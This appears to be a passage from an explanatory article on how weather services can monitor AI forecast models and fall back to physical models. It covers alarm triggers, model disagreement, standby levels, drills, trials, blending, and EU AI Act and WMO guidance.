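F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, which takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore made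 it wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

### What changes when the output is a forecast

A forecast monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error, because nobody can measure tomorrow's rain today. By contrast, a checking program can confirm that a list is in order, and a car can measure its distance to a wall. A car can also switch to a safe state by stopping, but a weather service has no equivalent.

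The physical model also differs from the kind of backup used in Simplex. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose second controller uses control laws from the older 747. Those laws were simple, and airlines had relied on them for over 25 years. ECMWF's physical model is far more complicated than a sorting program or a set of control laws, and it changes with each upgrade. It also shares an analysis with the learned model, so the two are not fully separate.

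The physical model is not always the safer choice either. Wessel and colleagues found the raw physical ensemble much worse than Google's learned ones on the heat records of 2022. For ECMWF's own ensembles, however, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that the raw physical forecasts were substantially better than the raw learned ones at every lead time examined, although post-processing narrowed the gap. The better-performing model can become the backup when the hazard, the region or the post-processing changes.

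An unnecessary switch can therefore replace a good forecast with a bad one. Automatic switching reduces the number of bad forecasts only if

chance that the main model is wrong, given an alarm > chance that the backup is wrong, given an alarm

Suppose a learned model is seriously wrong on 20 days in 1,000. A trigger flags 12 of those days, along with 49 (5%) of the other 980, so the learned model is wrong on only about 20% of the 61 flagged days. If the physical model is wrong on 25% of them, because unusual weather is hard for it too, switching automatically would give about 15 bad forecasts instead of 12. An alarm like this should lead to an expert review. An automatic switch makes sense when the main forecast is missing or obviously unusable.

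### Checks on the input and the output

The simplest triggers test whether the system is running and the data are usable. Hobbs and colleagues mention missing "heartbeat" signals, the regular messages that show a component is working, and values outside a reasonable range. A forecasting centre could also check that the learned model and the analysis are compatible versions, which would have stopped anyone from accidentally running the first version of AIFS on ECMWF's new analysis. Such checks should catch almost every crash or version mismatch, but they cannot detect when a plausible analysis has put a storm in the wrong place.

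Physical checks on the output work best against gross errors. A limit on wind speed would have caught the unstable GraphCast run in the experiment by Diggikar and colleagues. Checks can be more specific when a fault is already known. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned model that Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), has used operationally since March 2026. In forecasts more than about three days ahead, AICON produces unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coasts, always the same ones. A program could flag only those points.

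Unknown faults are harder to catch this way. According to interviews in *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), physical models "blow up" in a particular way as errors build up in their equations, while learned models go wrong less predictably. A check can also reject good forecasts along with bad ones, as the test of pressure and wind would have done in the experiment with withheld cyclones.

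None of the studies of triggers discussed here gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for switching between weather models. Most measure something related, such as how closely a warning score follows forecast error, so a service would have to measure both rates on its own past forecasts.

### Detectors for unfamiliar weather

An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognise cases unlike those in the training data. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, built one that estimates how likely an input and the model's prediction are to occur together. It includes the prediction because a model can respond strangely to an input that looks ordinary. On data that included simulated physics and satellite images, low likelihood correlated with large prediction errors. But a detector can show a strong correlation across all cases and still raise many false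 alarms among the few that matter. Raonić and colleagues call detecting such failures an open challenge.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains a basic weakness of such detectors. A network learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If a new case differs in some other feature, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar case, and the detector will miss it. Engineers can test a detector on unusual cases they have held back, but they cannot know before deployment whether future ones will resemble them.

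Someone also has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, suggest fitting a curve to the highest scores on record. For scores above a high level u,

chance of also exceeding a threshold τ ≈ (1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ describes how slowly very high scores become rarer. Suppose 5% of days with good forecasts score above u, σ is 1, and a service estimates ξ at 0.2. A threshold 9.2 above u should then cause one false alarm in ten years. If ξ is really 0.4, the same threshold causes one about every two and a half years. Spotorno and colleagues accordingly treat such a threshold as a fitted setting with no guaranteed false-alarm rate. They also combine the size of the mismatch with its persistence, so that one strange reading does not set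 off a switch.

A learned ensemble's own spread can trigger a fallback without extra computation, but it may be misleading. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026), a learned model forecast weekly sea levels skilfully at each of eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, but its predictions of how levels at different gauges vary together were worse than random draws from past records. An emergency agency that wants to know whether several ports will flood in the same week could therefore be misled by an ensemble that forecasts each port well. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, more training data did not remove the problem, and traditional physics-based models did not have it.

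### Disagreement between models

Comparing two models can catch an error only if they do not share it. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) compared the daily errors of Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physical model and found a correlation of 0.54. Both models also produced very poor forecasts for Europe for the same day in February. Models with large errors on the same day may still disagree, because one can be too warm and the other too cold. But if a learned model is badly wrong on 20 days and the physical model makes the same mistake on 6 of them, a trigger based on disagreement between the two can catch at most 14.

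When an alarm goes off, the error may be in the physical model. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) counted forecast "busts" from June 2024 to February 2026. It defined a bust as a six-day forecast in which the predicted and observed patterns of highs and lows in the middle atmosphere, measured as departures from normal, had a correlation below 40%. Over Europe, North America and East Asia, ECMWF's physical model had substantially more busts than AIFS. A hybrid had about as many as AIFS, but not always on the same dates, because the learned model that steered it was a slightly different version. Disagreement between even closely related models can therefore give some warning.

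A physical model from another centre would probably be a better check on an AI model than one from the same centre. Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, found that forecasts for British weather stations from AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, differed more from the Met Office's physical ensemble than from ECMWF's. They think this is because AIFS was trained on a reanalysis made with ECMWF's physical model. A national service that receives all its forecasts from ECMWF could gain an independent check by adding forecasts from another centre's physical model.

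### Jumps between successive forecasts

Many forecasters become suspicious when the forecast for a given day changes from one model run to the next. Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, tested this habit on 2,070 winter days, using 23 years of temperature forecasts from a single unchanged model. Disagreement between successive short-range forecasts was only weakly related to the accuracy of the latest one. Extending a trend across runs was hardly useful either. The model was coarse by today's standards, but few later studies could use such a long record from one model version.

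Small reversals are also too common to serve as alarms. In his training slides for forecasters, *Forecast Jumpiness*, Hewson (2017) notes that a "flip-flop" happens about half the time among any three successive forecasts. A trigger therefore needs a minimum jump size. *Evaluation of the Consistency of ECMWF Ensemble Forecasts* found occasional large jumps in the ensemble's predictions of broad weather patterns, mostly seven to nine days ahead, earlier than most services issue warnings.

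Learned models may set off such a trigger less often without being more accurate. Göcke and colleagues measured consistency with a flip-flop index, which adds up the changes that move a forecast away from the eventual outcome. If 50 mm of rain falls after forecasts of 30, 45, 35 and 50 mm, the index is 10, because the forecast dropped from 45 to 35. AICON had a lower index than DWD's physical model, ICON, for every variable tested. But AICON's forecasts are also smoother, and a model that always predicted the seasonal average would have an index of zero.

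A jump between successive forecasts can still matter because it changes what people should do. *On forecast (in)consistency in a hydro-meteorological chain* (Pappenberger and Cloke, 2011) treats such inconsistency as a key difficulty in deciding on flood warnings. A service can reasonably review any forecast that would cancel yesterday's warning, even if the jump is weak evidence about which run is right.

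### From an alarm to an issued warning

Forecasts of Typhoon Sinlaku, a Category 5 storm in the western Pacific in April 2026, disagreed in a way that a protocol has to handle. In the forecasts from 9 and 10 April, while the storm was fairly weak, AICON's track was better than ICON's. That changed on 11 and 12 April as the storm rapidly strengthened, so a rule to trust whichever model had done better two days before would have picked the wrong one. Part of AICON's track in the 12 April forecast lay outside the range of DWD's physical ensemble. Both models forecast too weak a storm, AICON more so.

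Suppose an island's weather service uses a learned model for its main forecast and runs a physical ensemble in parallel. A cyclone is 72 hours away, evacuating a coast takes 24 hours, and the next public bulletin is due at 07:00. The service now follows the procedure it agreed on before the season.

1. At 05:30 both forecasts arrive. Software confirms that the input data are complete and the versions match. If the learned forecast were missing, the bulletin would use the physical one automatically.
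2. At 05:35 the software compares the tracks. The learned model predicts landfall on the south coast, 220 km from the nearest member of the physical ensemble, and every member favours the north coast. The agreed limit is 150 km, so the software holds the bulletin and alerts the duty forecaster.
3. By 06:15 the forecaster has compared the first hours of both forecasts with satellite images. Both match the storm's present position to within 20 km, which settles nothing. A physical model from another centre, started from a different analysis, also predicts the south coast.
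4. At 06:30 the forecaster applies the agreed rule, which allows a choice of one track only if observations clearly contradict the other. They do not, so the warning covers both coasts. The forecaster takes the wind speeds from a physical hurricane model, because the learned model tends to make cyclones too weak.
5. At 07:00 the service issues the warning, states that the place of landfall is uncertain, and announces an update for 13:00. It does not order an evacuation yet, because that decision is not due for another 48 hours.

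If the forecaster had not responded by 06:45, the software would have issued the warning for both coasts on its own. This default leads to some unnecessary preparation, but it ensures that neither coast goes without a warning because a call went unanswered.

The service also needs a rule for ending the review. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as the alarm stops from "latched" systems, which wait until a separate condition is met. The island service uses a latched rule and keeps both coasts under warning until two successive runs agree to within 100 km. Without the latch, a difference hovering around 150 km could switch a warning on and off every six hours. The service records the alarm, the evidence and the decision, even if the storm turns away.

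The procedure works only if the forecaster has the time, independent evidence and authority to overrule the model.

### Standby levels and drills

A fallback is useful only if it can produce a warning before the hazard arrives. Engineers classify backups as cold, warm or hot standby, depending on how much of the system is already running. The times below are rough figures for a physical weather model.

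| Standby | What runs on an ordinary day | Time until it can support a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Nothing, though the service keeps the program and its settings | Days or weeks |
| Warm | Data assimilation and a reduced set of forecasts | Hours |
| Hot | Every forecast, with post-processing and public products | Minutes |

A physical model is poorly suited to cold standby, in which it stays off until needed. After months off, it has no recent forecast to use as a first guess, so it has to take a starting state from another system or rebuild one over several cycles. It also needs a large computer, which other users will probably have filled by then. A learned model needs little enough computing to be kept running on hot standby, provided it has an analysis to start from.

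The equipment that runs the model also needs a backup. Before AICON became operational, DWD arranged spare hardware, reserve computing capacity, constant monitoring and instructions for the operators on duty. It packaged the model with all the software it depends on, so that it behaves the same on different machines. DWD did not require AICON to reproduce every digit when rerunning a forecast, because that would have taken too much computing power. A test of the backup machine therefore has to allow small differences and check that they do not change a warning.

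A service can test its fallback through drills with the main system switched off. On a quiet day, it can hide the learned forecast from one team, which prepares the day's warnings from the physical model while another team serves the public as usual. It can then record how long the work took, which products were missing and which warnings differed from those issued. A separate drill should remove the physical analysis, to test whether the learned model can start from another centre's data.

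Rare drills provide little assurance that switching to the fallback will work. After 12 successful monthly drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A year of successful automatic nightly tests would bring that limit below 1%. Nightly tests would be enough to check the software, with a few full exercises a year for the staff.

### Trials before adoption

In a shadow trial, a new model runs under working conditions before anyone relies on it. DWD began running AICON around the clock on 2 September 2025 and made it fully operational on 2 March 2026. During those six months, its forecasters compared AICON with ICON and other models almost every day. They judged AICON about as good as ICON and useful in practice, but found that it tended to underpredict strong winds.

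The faults a trial can find depend on the seasons and lead times it covers. The live trial included no summer, when thunderstorms cause many flood warnings, so DWD also ran AICON on past cases from March to September 2025. AICON's advantage in surface forecasts was larger and lasted longer in summer, while its errors in the height of pressure surfaces were worse in winter. The forecasters mainly examined forecasts up to three days ahead, but the false coastal rain appears only at longer lead times. A shadow trial should cover at least a full year and every lead time that the service will use, and the criteria for passing should be set beforehand.

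Few machine-learning warning systems have reached this stage. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 324 papers and found that about 79% of the applications were research case studies, while the other 21% were prototypes or systems in use. Only 1% of the papers dealt with preparing for and responding to hazards, so little has been published on how switching between models affects the people who have to act on a warning.

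### When to retire an old model

A service can stop publishing an old model's forecast and keep the rest of the physical system. Learned models get training data and starting states from physical models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) adds benchmarks and, for some forecasts about a month ahead, the physical forecasts themselves. If physical modelling deteriorates, all of these deteriorate too. A service should therefore decide whether to stop a forecast separately from any decision about data assimilation.

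Average accuracy is a poor criterion for retiring an old model, because a less accurate model can still catch events that a better one misses. A more useful measure is the number of severe events for which only the old model gave a warning. If there were none among the last 90 severe events, the rule of three implies that the old model could still be the only one to catch up to about 3% of future ones, or about one a year if 30 occur annually. Whether catching one more event a year justifies the expense of keeping the old model depends on the hazard and on the model's false alarms.

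Before retiring a model, a service could require that

- the replacement has passed a full-year trial, including a test on past extremes outside its training data;
- every table, correction and warning program that used the old model works with the new one;
- another independent forecast remains available for comparison;
- staff can restart the old model for an agreed period, and have done so in a drill.

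The requirement for an independent forecast is the hardest to meet. A second AI model trained on the same reanalysis would meet the wording of the requirement but might fail in the same storms as the first.

### Permanent blending or a reserved fallback

A service can blend the physical model with the learned one every day instead of holding the physical model in reserve. Nkuiate and colleagues tested this with temperature forecasts for British stations from November 2024 to January 2025. They combined the ensemble version of AIFS with the Met Office's high-resolution physical ensemble, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was better at each lead time. The blend beat both ensembles at every lead time up to five days. They chose the better ensemble using scores from the same months, which slightly overstates the blend's skill.

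For the score they used, in which lower is better, the benefit follows from a formula:

blend's score = weighted average of the two scores − w₁ × w₂ × D

The weights are w₁ and w₂, and D measures how far apart the two forecasts are. Suppose the models score 1.0 and 1.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and D is 0.5. The weighted average is 1.04, and the difference between the models reduces it by 0.08, so the blend scores 0.96, better than either model. If the forecasts were nearly identical, D would be close to zero and the blend would be worse than the better model alone.

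Blending the Met Office ensemble with ECMWF's physical ensemble did almost as well as blending it with ECMWF's learned ensemble, so the gain did not depend on a learned model. Blending ECMWF's two ensembles did worse than either of these at almost all lead times, and blending all three did best. The results support keeping models from different centres, but they concern ordinary temperatures and winds, and a blend that is better on average could still do badly in a record storm.

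Any blend, like NOAA's pooled ensemble, can hide disagreement that would otherwise trigger a review. If a learned model with 80% of the weight gives a flood a 2% chance and the physical model gives it 60%, the blended chance is 13.6%. A reservoir operator who acts at 20% would do nothing and might never learn of the physical model's higher estimate. Spotorno and colleagues add that mixing outputs makes sense only if the mixture has a physical meaning. Averaging two storm tracks can put the storm on a coast that neither model predicts, whereas a blend of probabilities can keep the two possible landfalls separate. Formal proofs of safety are also difficult for blending designs, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

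When one model drops out of a blend, the weights and statistical corrections no longer fit the models that remain. A blend therefore works as a fallback only if the service has tested settings for each combination of models it might have to use. Three models can be available in seven combinations.

For most services with enough computing power, the best arrangement is probably to blend the AI and physical forecasts for routine use, keep each model's forecast visible, and have a corrected version of each ready to use alone. Blending keeps the physical model ready to take over because it runs every day. Holding the physical model in reserve makes more sense for a service that can run it only occasionally, or whose two models are too alike for blending to help.

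### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically, and developers and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. People who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it.

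The Act also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but it does not require a second model in every case, and it never requires a physical model.

These duties mostly do not apply to hazard forecasting, because the Act does not list weather, flood or earthquake forecasting as high-risk uses. The closest entries cover safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and also cover systems that prioritize emergency dispatch. A learned flood forecast that only informs a forecaster is therefore probably not high-risk, but it could be if it automatically controlled a waterworks or closed a road.

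The Act's duties on listed high-risk uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so affected services need to check the Act's amended text for the date in force. Other binding duties can come from national law or from a service's contracts with airports, power companies and other customers.

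### What WMO and the US National Academies advise

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) adopted a call on AI at a congress in October 2025 and published it that November. According to WMO (2025), AI "must complement, not replace" existing scientific forecasting methods and infrastructure. In the call, WMO invites governments, companies and researchers to work together, but it creates no legal duty to keep a physical model. The announcement gives no minimum standard for a backup.

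WMO's *Artificial intelligence* recommends rigorous verification before operational use. Under its guidance, physical models help check whether AI results are plausible, and human experts remain responsible for evaluating them. In one of WMO's pilot projects, forecasters in Malawi run a Norwegian machine-learning model themselves and compare it with their existing forecasts. This shows that a small weather service can run such a trial without a supercomputer.

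The National Academies report is also advice, and most of its examples are vehicles and robots. It concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives too little weight to rare events. Its remedies include requiring a set accuracy for each kind of situation, so that good results in common cases cannot make up for failures in dangerous ones. A weather service could apply this by setting separate standards for flash floods, windstorms and heatwaves.

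The report also recommends that a separate team write the test requirements and collect the test data. At a forecasting centre that runs both kinds of model, the staff who maintain the physical model could serve as this team and choose the cases used to test the learned model.
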